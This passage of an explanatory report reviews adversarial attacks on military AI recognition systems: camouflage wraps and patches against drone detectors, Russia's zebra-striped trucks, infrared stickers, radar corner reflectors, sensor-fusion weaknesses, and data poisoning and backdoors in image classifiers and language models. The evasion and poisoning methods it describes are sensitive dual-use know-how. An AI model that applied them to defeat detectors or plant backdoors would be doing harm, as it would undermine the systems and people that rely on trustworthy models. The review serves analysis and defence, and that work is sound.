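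A drone also takes many pictures as it approaches. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with a 17 per cent miss rate would miss the car in five consecutive frames about once in 7,000 tries. Consecutive frames look alike, so the real risk of missing all five is much higher, but a vehicle is not well hidden if the detector finds it in most frames.

Di and colleagues also had results from a computer simulation and from a scale model. These are the changes in the miss rate, in percentage points, when the camouflage was added:

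| | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | +30.7 | +34.0 | +50.2 |
| Scale model | −11.7 | +7.6 | +30.0 |
| Real car | +13.1 | +5.8 | +2.5 |

RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, looked the most vulnerable of the three in simulation and was the least vulnerable on the real car. Anyone who had ranked these detectors by their digital results would have picked the wrong one. The paper describes a steady weakening from simulation to model to car, but YOLOv5 doesn't fit, since it missed the camouflaged model less often than the plain one. (It also made many more false detections.)

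The test put the camouflage at a disadvantage in some ways. An earlier project had optimised the pattern on a different car and against YOLOv3. Di and colleagues had to stretch and crop it to fit the Peugeot, and enlarge it from 1:24 scale. A pattern made for this car and a particular detector would probably do better. But an enemy who doesn't know the detector would face some of the same disadvantages.

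Di and colleagues took 26 overhead photographs from a drone, in which detectors labeled the wrapped car a snowboard, a cell phone or a bottle. They conclude that detectors are especially vulnerable from overhead, because the roof fills most of the view and the wheels are out of sight. That is plausible, but they report no overhead miss rates for either the wrapped car or the plain one. Everyday photographs rarely show cars from directly overhead, so these detectors might mislabel an unwrapped car too.

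### What the camera does to a pattern

**Distance** removes detail. If each pixel of an image covers 3 centimetres of ground, an 84-centimetre patch is 28 pixels wide. From twice as high, each pixel covers 6 centimetres, so the patch is only 14 pixels wide and any finer detail blends into its surroundings. The TNO perturbation avoided this loss because the attacker added it directly to the image at full resolution, however far away the vehicle was, so its success at 4,000 metres is little evidence of how well paint would work.

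The penalty that favours smooth shapes helps with this, but only up to a point. When Woo and Lee varied its weight, their ground strips lowered objectness by 33 per cent with no penalty, 81 per cent with a mild one, and 47 per cent with a heavy one, which turned the strips almost a single colour.

**Motion** blurs the image along the direction of flight. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and its shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second, it travels 30 centimetres during the exposure. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres, every point smears over 6 pixels. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025), from China's Air Force Engineering University, tries to make a patch that still works when blurred. The program adds blur in random directions while it optimises the patch, and removes fine detail that the blur would destroy anyway. The attack targeted a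 YOLOv5 model that detected cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs.

With almost no blur, an ordinary optimised patch and the new one both succeeded about 88 per cent of the time. With 8 pixels of blur, the ordinary patch succeeded 42 per cent of the time and the new one 62 per cent. Preparing for blur evidently helps, but the experiments used simulated blur and patches pasted into photographs, so the word "physical" in the title describes an aim rather than what was tested. Part of the effect again came from simply covering the vehicle, since a random patch of the same size hid about half of the vans and buses, while the optimised one hid 90 per cent or more.

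**Angle** matters in two ways. A roof seen from 30 degrees above the horizon looks half as deep as it does from directly overhead, so a patch on it spans half as many pixels in that direction. The pattern may also appear rotated. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested a printed patch indoors, meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting nearby objects such as a cup and a tennis racket. The patch still worked when they tilted it up to 40 degrees away from the camera, but failed when they rotated it more than 20 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise. A truck seen from a drone overhead rotates in the same way when it changes course. The circular patterns in the aircraft study were a response to this problem.

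**Light** changes the colours and contrast that reach the camera. In the indoor tests, dim light did little harm to the patch, but too much light turned the brightest areas pure white and the patch stopped working. The wrap on the Peugeot, by contrast, worked better in daylight. YOLOv5 missed the car in 17 per cent of daytime images but in only 8 per cent of those taken between late afternoon and dusk. Di and colleagues think the camera could no longer record the fine texture in the dimmer light, so the detector relied on the car's outline. The two results are compatible because the cameras, patterns and light levels differed. Woo and Lee's roof patch had its best result in shade and its worst in full sun.

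**Printed colour** is a problem even before the camera is involved. The penalty for unprintable colours accounts for the ink but not for the light that falls on it. Schack and colleagues lit their scene with a coloured lamp, then simulated the effect digitally as closely as they could. The patch cut the detector's mean average precision to 0.14 in the simulation, but under the real lamp it was 0.40. A digital test can therefore overstate how well a print will work, even if it includes random colour changes.

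The Chinese study uses printable, medium-saturation colours taken from photographs of the surroundings, so that the patch also blends in better. Adhikari and colleagues found that muted colours made a patch much less effective. The patches in the newer Chinese study did not seem to have this problem, perhaps because their colours were less muted or because the patches were larger, up to a third of the width of the vehicle's bounding box.

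**A partial view of the pattern** leaves the detector other parts of the vehicle to recognize. A roof patch can't be seen from the road. Even the full wrap left the Peugeot's windows, wheels and headlights exposed, and when these were in view, detectors tended to find the car or call it a truck or a bus. Being mistaken for a truck would do little to protect a military vehicle, since the drone would probably attack a truck too.

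### Zebra stripes in Ukraine

Photographs of Russian Ural and Kamaz trucks covered in white markings began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two styles, fairly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls, both of which extend over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then stepping up drone attacks on supply routes far behind the front. It used drones including the US-made Hornet, whose software can pick out possible targets for an operator to confirm or change.

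The style recalls the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle made it hard for a submarine crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope, which they had to do before firing a torpedo. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, cites Defense Express's objection that AI recognition doesn't rely on such measurements. The objection is fair, but it only rules out the original reason for dazzle, and stripes could still confuse AI in some other way.

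Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, gives that other reason in *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Lab. He explains that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the images used to train the classifier. A model learns whatever features go together with a label in its training data. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy similarly explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* that Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, so these become part of what the model recognises.

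If nearly every Kamaz truck in the training data is dark green, a detector may have learned to rely on that color as well as on the cab, cargo bed and three axles. White stripes remove the color clue and break up the edges of those parts. Whoever paints them doesn't need to compute a pattern or know which detector the drone carries.

The experiments above give this idea some support, since random patterns reduced detection considerably when they covered enough of a vehicle. But the Peugeot's wrap was at least as strange as a zebra pattern, and detectors trained on everyday photographs of cars in every colour mostly still found the car. A military detector trained on one type of truck in one colour could be easier to confuse, so the result would depend on how varied the Ukrainian training data are, which outsiders don't know.

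Any success would probably be short-lived. Humphreys expects that developers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the pattern, and developers would have to retrain it again. AI experts cited in *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, also expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence innovation platform, told the broadcaster that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt to it.

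It is harder to say who gains from a long series of such changes. A soldier can paint a new pattern on a truck much faster than developers can collect thousands of photographs of that pattern. But developers can prepare for patterns that do not exist yet by digitally adding random ones to the trucks in their existing images. Retraining also has risks. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report that Modern Ghana republished, that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might start to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

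The larger problem with the stripes is that people notice them. Newdick points out that the painted trucks are far more conspicuous than ordinary ones, so the scheme makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see them, even through a drone's camera. Because nothing else on the battlefield looks like the stripes, a drone could also be trained to detect them, and any vehicle it found that way would be Russian.

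The paint would therefore matter most while software searches for targets. An operator who supervises several drones may look closely only at what the software marks, and could miss a striped truck that it doesn't mark. Once an operator has selected the truck, the stripes may be no help, and their strong contrast might even make the truck easier to track. Russian bloggers have nevertheless described the paint as a defence against the Hornet's guidance in the last phase of its flight.

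Many drones also carry thermal cameras, and paint that changes only a truck's colour does nothing to hide its hot engine from them.

### Did the stripes work?

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published figures that would answer this question. The public evidence consists of opinions, some from people with an interest in the answer. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Army 3 Magazine, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," according to Oddity Central's *Russia Uses WWI-Era Zebra Camouflage to Protect Its Vehicles*. He may be right, but a commander is unlikely to say publicly that the enemy's camouflage is working.

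In the France 24 report, a Russian military blogger says such patterns are unlikely to affect the modern algorithms in attack drones, but adds that only combat will show whether they do. His doubts carry a little more weight because they go against his own side's interest. In July, Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) still said only that an AI "may not realize" what a striped truck is, and noted that people were still flying the drones remotely.

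Photographs of burnt-out striped trucks would show only that the paint doesn't protect every truck. To judge whether it helps, researchers would need to know how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, how many of each the drones attacked, and whether software or a person found them first. Ukraine's drone units may have much of this in their recordings. They could also run their detectors over footage of striped trucks and count how many they miss, which would take an afternoon, but they have good reason to keep any result secret.

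### Optimised patterns, improvised paint and decoys

The reports from Ukraine describe the zebra trucks as having white paint over standard green, and give no sign that anyone computed the patterns. The patches in the experiments were computed, so results for one do not apply to the other. A decoy differs from both because it gives the detector something to find.

| | Optimised pattern | Improvised pattern | Decoy |
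|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The wrapped Peugeot | Zebra stripes on trucks | Outline of an aircraft painted on the ground |
| **What the maker needs** | The detector or a similar one | Paint | Knowledge of what the real target looks like |
| **Intended error** | Vehicle missed or misnamed | Vehicle missed or misnamed | Target reported where there is none |
| **Likely weakness** | A different detector | Training images that include the pattern | Lack of heat, height or movement |

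An older example of the improvised method is the tyres that Russia laid across the wings of its bombers in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said a year later that tyres on the wings made it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. She gave no figures, but a statement from an official in her position is better evidence than anything yet available on the stripes. However, it concerns parked aircraft seen from above, where a few dozen tyres can change much of the outline, while paint leaves the outline of a truck on a road unchanged.

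Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and other equipment at its bases to draw strikes away from the real ones, according to Euromaidan Press. These may be meant for people studying satellite images as much as for AI, and there are no published results for either. Suppose an airfield has 10 real bombers and 10 painted outlines, and a detector reports 9 of the bombers and 6 of the outlines. An attacker who sends one drone to each of these 15 targets wastes 40 per cent of the drones. If tyres on the wings then cut the number of bombers reported to 5, the share wasted rises to 55 per cent, even though the outlines are no more convincing.

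Painted decoys may be harder to counter through training than stripes. A detector that misses striped trucks can learn from pictures of them. But a detector that mistakes a well-painted outline for an aircraft is responding to the same shape it uses to find real aircraft, so making it stricter will also make it miss some real ones. Checking for shadows, engine heat or movement helps more, because a painted outline has none of these.

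## Are infrared and radar recognition harder to fool?

Thermal and radar images are harder for an enemy to alter than photographs, because printed colour barely affects them. But the models that process these images seem no more robust than others. In the Dutch experiments on military video described earlier, the perturbation lowered the detector's scores even more on infrared footage than on visible-light footage. Any protection comes from the physics of the sensor, and in infrared a few cheap materials have been enough to defeat it.

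### What a thermal camera measures

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that arrives from each point in a scene and displays it in shades of grey. Two properties decide how warm a surface looks. One is its actual temperature. The other is its *emissivity*, the share of the maximum possible radiation that it gives off at that temperature. An opaque surface with a low emissivity reflects its surroundings instead. Added up over all wavelengths, the apparent temperature in kelvins is

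$$T_{\text{apparent}} = \left[\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{surroundings}}^4\right]^{1/4}$$

Repainting a surface in another colour usually barely changes its infrared image, because most paints have an emissivity of about 0.95 whatever their colour. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C, a car roof at 27 °C looks about 25 °C to an infrared camera whether it is painted red or green. Aluminium foil at the same temperature, with an emissivity of 0.1, looks like −17 °C. To change the infrared image, an attacker has to heat the surface, cool it or cover it with another material. *MEC-Patch* (2026) uses such differences in emissivity to attack visible and infrared detectors.

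Colour affects infrared images indirectly in sunshine, because dark paint absorbs more light and gets hotter. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses this link to design one patch for both visible-light and infrared cameras. The infrared effect would fade after sunset.

### A search with very few numbers

A hot or cold patch has no fine texture, so an attacker can optimise only its shape, size and position. This suits particle swarm optimisation, which needs no gradient. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used it to hide pedestrians with simple dark shapes. An ellipse takes four numbers, two for its centre and two for its axes. The program cuts off any part of a shape that falls outside the person's outline. Because this is a yes-or-no test, the researchers rejected a method that estimates gradients from queries.

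The target was a YOLOv3 detector that the researchers had trained on thermal images from FLIR, a camera maker. Each particle was one shape, scored by the detector's objectness, which is its confidence that an object is present. For the physical tests, the researchers stuck cold patches costing under 5 dollars in total inside people's clothing and filmed the wearers from 2 to 6 metres away.

| Shape | Numbers to choose | Digital success (%) | Average queries | Physical success (%) |
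|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 8 | 93.1 | 71.7 | 61.1 |
| Triangle | 6 | 86.8 | 113.1 | 61.2 |
| Ellipse | 4 | 100 | 2.6 | 96.2 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 91.3 per cent for the lines and 133.1 queries for the triangle.)

The ellipse's 2.6 queries are little evidence that the swarm helps. Even a swarm of ten particles needs ten queries to score its random starting positions, so most of these ellipses must have worked before any particle had moved. Tiliwalidi and colleagues also reran a 2023 attack that also used PSO, in this case to arrange hot and cold patches on a grid. It succeeded on 37.3 per cent of the digital images and needed 694 queries. As in the image experiments with squares, the shape seems to matter more than the swarm.

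The attack also depends on contrast. When the researchers made the lines a mid-grey close to that of the pedestrians, its success rate in digital tests fell from 93.1 to 46.7 per cent. The cold patches stay at 24 °C for more than four hours, so they would presumably be of little help to someone whose clothes are already near that temperature.

The physical tests took place at very short distances, and their results vary a lot. The two lines hid people in 97.7 per cent of cases at 5 metres but in only 37.2 per cent at 2 metres. These results don't show what a drone would detect from several hundred metres.

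In digital tests on vehicles, all three shapes succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time against YOLOv3. Against DETR, the transformer-based detector, lines and triangles succeeded less than half the time and ellipses only 7.1 per cent of the time. Of the digital pedestrian images that fooled YOLOv3, at most 6.1 per cent also fooled DETR, so an attacker who can't query the actual detector would lose most of the advantage.

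Pi, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital thermal infrared detector attack via free velocity and rollback mutation*, tried to improve the swarm itself. Their method, TID-Attack, addresses a weakness of PSO. When a particle is at both its own best position and the swarm's, only inertia keeps it moving. With an inertia of 0.7, its velocity falls below 3 per cent of the original within ten rounds, even if a much better solution lies elsewhere. TID-Attack uses a new velocity rule, "free velocity", to balance wide and local searching. Its "rollback mutation" moves a stuck particle to a distant area, where it starts searching again.

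TID-Attack was tested digitally on YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 with three infrared datasets: FLIR-ADAS V2, KAIST, and CVC-09 (day and night). The abstract claims higher success rates and fewer queries than competing methods but gives no figures for either. It also calls TID-Attack the first PSO attack on infrared detectors, which seems to conflict with the 2023 attack that Tiliwalidi and colleagues reran.

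### Infrared attacks on real cars

For vehicles, *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) is better evidence than any of these digital tests. The researchers built a 3D thermal model of a car, used it to design aluminium stickers, and put them on two real Mercedes-Benz A200L cars. The stickers hid the cars from a Faster R-CNN detector with a success rate of 91.49 per cent, across a range of angles, distances and scenes. By comparison, Faster R-CNN detected the Peugeot slightly more often with the printed wrap than without it.

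*Fractal Camouflage* uses particle swarm optimisation to tune branched patterns that repeat at several scales, so that they can disturb both fine detail and overall shape. It reports 97.54 per cent in physical infrared tests.

These experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison with visible light, but they don't support the idea that a thermal camera is a safe fallback. The attacks may work because a thermal image of a car contains so little detail that a few cold shapes change much of the information available to the detector. A military vehicle would be harder to disguise this way in some respects, because its engine and exhaust get hot and bare aluminium would make it easier for people to spot in daylight.

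### How radar pictures a vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar records the echoes of its pulses at each point along the path of the aircraft or satellite carrying it, and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them. The method works at night and through cloud. A vehicle shows up as a cluster of bright points, where edges and corners reflect the pulses back, next to a dark shadow where the pulses couldn't reach. The points change with the viewing direction.

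Most research on recognising vehicles in radar images uses MSTAR, a dataset that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It contains ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 and a bulldozer, each imaged from all sides. At about 30 centimetres per pixel, a 7-metre tank is only 23 pixels long.

Classifiers commonly score 96 to 99 per cent on this dataset, but these scores overstate how well they recognise vehicles. The images of each vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a model can partly learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) show a model that attends more to the background than to the target. They exploited this by warping the images, allowing more movement in the background, and fooled eight classifiers on an average of 79 per cent of images.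 They concede that such warping would be hard for an enemy to produce physically.

### Pixels against reflectors

An ordinary pixel attack on a radar image has the same problem. It may require a pattern of brightness that no arrangement of real objects would produce, and the attacker would have to break into the radar's processing to insert it. Researchers have therefore turned to *scattering points*, simple mathematical descriptions of objects that return an echo. In the standard model each point has seven parameters, among them its position, length, orientation and strength. The program computes how the points would look on radar and adds the result to the image of the vehicle:

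$$X_{\text{adv}} = X + I(\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_N)$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $\theta_i$ holds the parameters of one point and $I$ is the radar image of all $N$ points. The search can change only the $\theta_i$, so it has far less freedom than one that can change every pixel.

Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, ran both kinds of attack on one MSTAR classifier. This is how it did without any defence:

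| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Pixels, FGSM, limit 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Pixels, PGD, limit 0.005 | 0.0 |
| One scattering point on the vehicle | 59.2 |
| Three scattering points on the vehicle | 30.5 |
| Three scattering points, placed more freely | 27.7 |

When the attack was restricted to scattering points, the classifier correctly identified nearly a third of the images. That is much better than zero, but still very poor for a recognition system.

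*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the freer attack in the last row. This attack can place points in the radar shadow, where a real object would return almost nothing. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023, with the US Army Research Laboratory) uses an attack that rewards placing points on the vehicle, where they could also move with it. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, one point fooled nine classifiers between 50 and 89 per cent of the time, and three points fooled them between 77 and 100 per cent of the time.

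Even these points are only partly physical. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) calls such attacks "pseudo physics" because they ignore the actual imaging process. A list of seven parameters also doesn't specify what object a soldier would need to attach to a tank.

### Four metal corners

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, start from an object that anyone can make. A corner reflector is three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box, and it sends a radar pulse back roughly the way it came. Its strongest echo, for square plates of side $a$ and wavelength $\lambda$, has a radar cross-section of

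$$\sigma = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

A corner reflector with 30-centimetre plates has a radar cross-section of about 310 square metres at the 3.1-centimetre wavelength used for MSTAR, the same as a metal ball 20 metres across. Reflectors are therefore a cheap way to add bright points to a radar image.

Each reflector covers about a quarter of a circle, so the researchers pointed four of them in evenly spaced directions. The search chose 13 numbers: a position and a tilt for each reflector, and one compass angle for the whole set. It then simulated the echoes and the radar's processing for many viewing directions, because the attacker would not know which direction the aircraft would come from. The target was AConvNet, a network designed for radar images.

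| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4 |
| 3, optimised | Nothing | 40.7 |
| 4, optimised | Nothing | 69.1 |
| 8, optimised | Nothing | 82.2 |
| 1, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| 1, optimised | Exact direction | 99.2 |

The random arrangement serves as a control, showing that bright spots alone do little harm and that nearly all of the effect comes from the reflectors' positions and angles. By contrast, visible patches on vehicles often owed much of their effect to covering part of the vehicle.

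Knowing the radar's direction helps an attacker a great deal. An attacker might know it if the radar is on a satellite, since satellites follow predictable orbits, but an aircraft can approach from anywhere. The 99.2 per cent figure is still an ideal case, because the program tested each reflector only on the image used to optimise it.

With 2,400 candidate arrangements for each method, PSO reached only 48.1 per cent, about the same as differential evolution, while a genetic algorithm reached 63.6 per cent. Further tuning raised the genetic algorithm to the 69.1 per cent in the table, but PSO got no such tuning. Each candidate had to be scored from every side. At one image per 10 degrees for two radar heights, 2,400 candidates require about 173,000 queries, which nobody could make against an enemy's radar in service.

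All of this was done in simulation, and according to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, and it doesn't account for parts of the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector. They also had to guess how bright a reflector would appear, because MSTAR does not record absolute signal strength. Reflectors at some of the computed positions might obstruct a hatch or a sight.

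However, a trial with real reflectors looks feasible. The Finnish company ICEYE alone was operating 48 radar satellites in 2025, so an army could put reflectors on its own vehicles and order radar images of them.

These attacks also count as successful if the classifier mistakes a T-72 for a BMP-2, even though an enemy might attack either one just as readily. Reflectors make the vehicle brighter, so they could even help a detector searching open country for bright objects.

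To hide something from radar, an attacker needs to weaken its echo. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) subtracted an optimised pattern, or patch, from radar images of ships. The average precision of a YOLOv5 detector fell from 97.9 to 37.2 per cent. The share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false alarms rose from about one in 23 images to one per image. Their patch did much better than three older ones, but they placed it on the ships and the older ones at random, so the comparison is weak evidence that their patch is better.

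They suggest, but didn't test, that a jammer could produce the pattern by transmitting towards the radar. This would be difficult because, to darken a chosen spot, the jammer's signal has to cancel the real echo. The wavelength is only a few centimetres, and the signal's timing has to be accurate to a fraction of that. The enemy can also locate the jammer from its transmissions.

### Does combining sensors help?

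RAND, the US research organisation, argues that fusing data from different kinds of sensor can reduce the risk from adversarial attacks. A printed pattern meant to fool a camera doesn't hide an engine's heat from an infrared sensor, and aluminium stickers meant to fool radar stand out on a green truck in camera images. A single object would therefore have to fool every sensor from the same angle and at the same moment.

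How much using both sensors helps depends on how the system combines them. Suppose an attack hides a truck from the visible detector in 60 per cent of images and from the thermal detector in 50 per cent, and that these failures are independent. Suppose also that the visible detector raises false alarms in 5 per cent of empty scenes and the thermal detector in 4 per cent.

| Rule for reporting a truck | Truck missed (%) | False alarm in an empty scene (%) |
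|---|---|---|
| Visible detector alone | 60 | 5 |
| Thermal detector alone | 50 | 4 |
| Either detector | 30 | 8.8 |
| Both detectors must agree | 80 | 0.2 |

Requiring both cameras to detect the truck makes it easier to hide than with one camera, although it almost eliminates false alarms. It is also optimistic to assume that the cameras' errors are independent when an attacker designs one pattern to fool both.

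Many newer systems have no explicit rule. A single network takes in both images and learns how to combine them. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, attacked three such detectors, including one called COMO, and built up their attack in stages. These are the results for COMO on vehicles filmed by drone:

| What the attack changes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
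| Visible patch only | 32.3 |
| Patch plus its predicted effect in infrared | 53.1 |
| The same, but made to look like a natural surface | 44.2 |
| The same, with the vehicle's infrared image moved aside | 60.2 |

The first row supports the case for fusion, because when the patch altered only the visible picture, the detector still found the vehicle in about two thirds of images. But when the attack altered both channels, it succeeded more than half the time. In further tests on COMO with four datasets, *CDUPatch*, which uses bold black and white blocks, succeeded between 24 and 55 per cent of the time.

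The last row shows a different weakness, which is that the network relies on an object being in the same place in both images and makes mistakes when it isn't. Zhu and colleagues created the mismatch digitally, by cutting the vehicle out of the infrared image, filling the hole and pasting the vehicle back up to 48 pixels away in each direction. An enemy could not do this to a real truck, because the heat it gives off would still appear where the truck is.

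Ordinary motion might do it, though. If the two cameras take their pictures a tenth of a second apart, a truck travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres, or 15 pixels at 10 centimetres per pixel. The patch was also never printed or viewed through a thermal camera. Its infrared effect was predicted by a model that had learned how colours tend to look in infrared.

### When one sensor dominates

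A network that learns to combine two sensors may come to rely mostly on one, so an attacker needs to fool only that one, even though the owner believes both must be fooled. Suppose the network gives the thermal score a weight of 0.8 and the visible score 0.2, and reports a truck when the total exceeds 0.5. A plain truck scores 0.9 on both, for a total of 0.9. If cold stickers lower its thermal score to 0.3, the total drops to 0.42 and the system misses the truck, even though the visible score is still 0.9. If a pattern instead cut the visible score to zero, the total would be 0.72 and the system would still report the truck.

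The visible patch's 32.3 per cent success rate suggests something similar, because the infrared image in those cases was not enough for COMO to detect the vehicle. This is not proof, since Zhu and colleagues did not measure how much COMO relies on each channel, and some of those vehicles may already have been faint in infrared.

Conditions can also force a system to rely on one sensor, whatever its network has learned. At night a visible camera contributes little, so aluminium stickers may be all an attacker needs. Under thick cloud, a high-flying aircraft may have only its radar. The order in which the sensors work also matters. If software picks targets from radar images and sends a drone to inspect them with its cameras, the drone will not be sent to a vehicle that the radar software missed.

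## How can an enemy corrupt the data that military AI learns from or reads?

An enemy can poison the examples that a model learns from, or plant false material where a finished system will read it. In experiments, poisoning has given image classifiers and language models faults that ordinary tests miss. Planted material mainly threatens decision-support systems, which read reports, messages and web pages as well as images. Laboratory evidence for both methods is good, but evidence from real conflicts is limited and mostly concerns civilian chatbots.

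### Moving a boundary with two examples

Suppose a toy classifier sorts vehicles by length alone. It calculates the average length of the civilian vehicles and of the military vehicles in its training data, then puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The civilian vehicles are 4, 5, 5 and 6 metres long and the military ones 8, 9, 9 and 10 metres, so the boundary is at 7 metres. The classifier correctly labels a 7.5-metre army truck "military".

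In **label flipping**, the attacker leaves the images alone and changes some labels. In **clean-label poisoning**, every label stays correct and the attacker alters or adds images instead. Either method can move the boundary:

| Training data | Civilian average (m) | Military average (m) | Boundary (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| One 8-metre and one 9-metre army truck relabeled "civilian" | 6.2 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
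| Two 12-metre coaches added, correctly labeled "civilian" | 7.3 | 9.0 | 8.2 |

The 7.5-metre truck now passes as civilian in both cases. Someone who checked every label would catch the flipped ones but find nothing wrong with the coaches. *Checkerboard* (2026) notes that correct labels make this kind of poisoning harder to audit. But *NT-ML* (2025) reports that clean-label attacks succeed less often than attacks with false labels.

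An attacker has to corrupt a lot of data to move a boundary. If the training set held 8,000 vehicles in the same proportions, the attacker would have to flip 2,000 labels to move it as far. The damage also shows up in ordinary tests, because the model starts to misclassify ordinary trucks.

A **backdoor** avoids both problems. Suppose the classifier can also see whether a vehicle has a certain mark on its roof, and computes

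$$s = L - 7 - 6m$$

where $L$ is the length in metres and $m$ is 1 if the mark is present and 0 if not. A score above 0 means "military". A 10-metre truck scores 3 without the mark and −3 with it. To get the model to learn the weight of 6, the attacker slips in a few pictures of marked trucks labeled "civilian". The clean pictures never show the mark, so however many there are, none of them contradicts the lesson. For the same reason, a test on clean pictures reveals nothing.

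Researchers test a poisoned model on both clean images and images that contain the attacker's trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does this after adding a trigger, a small white square, to 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training images and giving those images a false label. A real defender can't run the test on images with the trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like.

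An enemy can poison some training data without breaking into any system, because it partly controls what reconnaissance cameras film. Russia's zebra-striped trucks could poison data this way by accident. If a detector retrained on images of them learns to treat stripes as a sign of a truck, a striped tarpaulin might work as a decoy.

### How much data does an attacker need?

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO tested a backdoor attack on a military vehicle detector by adding visible patches to a small set of vehicle images. The attack worked only after they had poisoned a substantial share of the data, and they doubt that it would be practical.

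The researchers chose a visible patch because soldiers could print one and fix it to a tank. A faint change to the pixels would require access to the enemy's cameras or data, which the researchers expect strict security to prevent. They also expect testers to notice a detector that fails on a whole class of vehicle without any trigger. They worry about the supply of training data, because military developers often need public datasets or pretrained models, and nobody inspects a large public dataset by hand.

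Results for language models look much worse for the defender. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

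The two results may not conflict, because TNO's is a share of the training data and the other is an absolute number. If a detector learns from 1,000 images and the attack needs a fifth of them, that is only 200 images. Testing the same attack on a much larger set of military images would show whether the share or the number matters. Liezenga and colleagues say the lack of such datasets holds this research back.

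The figure of 250 also has limits, because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones. Companies also train models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive this training. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

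In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, a study involving the German defence electronics company Hensoldt, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) altered MSTAR radar images of military vehicles. In one test, they set a single background pixel to a brightness that indicated the vehicle's type. In another, they added a faint noise pattern to the background, different for each type. They did this to every image in the training data.

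| Change to the training images | Accuracy on images altered the same way (%) | Accuracy on original images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.1 |
| One background pixel | 99.3 | 92.7 |
| Whole background | 99.9 | 82.2 |

An army that tested the model on data from the same corrupted source would see a score above 99 per cent and suspect nothing. The poisoned models lost accuracy, although the paper presents its method, which uses tensor networks instead of ordinary neural networks, as robust to poisoning. The method does help detect poisoning, because the researchers could compute how much each pixel mattered to the model, and the altered pixel stood out.

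In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to design backdoor triggers for radar classifiers, including ones trained on MSTAR. The algorithm searches for a trigger that works often, changes the image little, and keeps the model's ordinary accuracy close to that of a clean model. They report better results than five other attacks. The trigger consists of changed pixels, so an enemy would have to insert it into the radar's processing, as with the pixel attacks described earlier.

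When allies use federated training to build a model together, each trains on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The others can't inspect those images, so one corrupt partner can plant a backdoor in everyone's model. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes a defense that gives suspicious contributions less weight.

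### Systems that read reports

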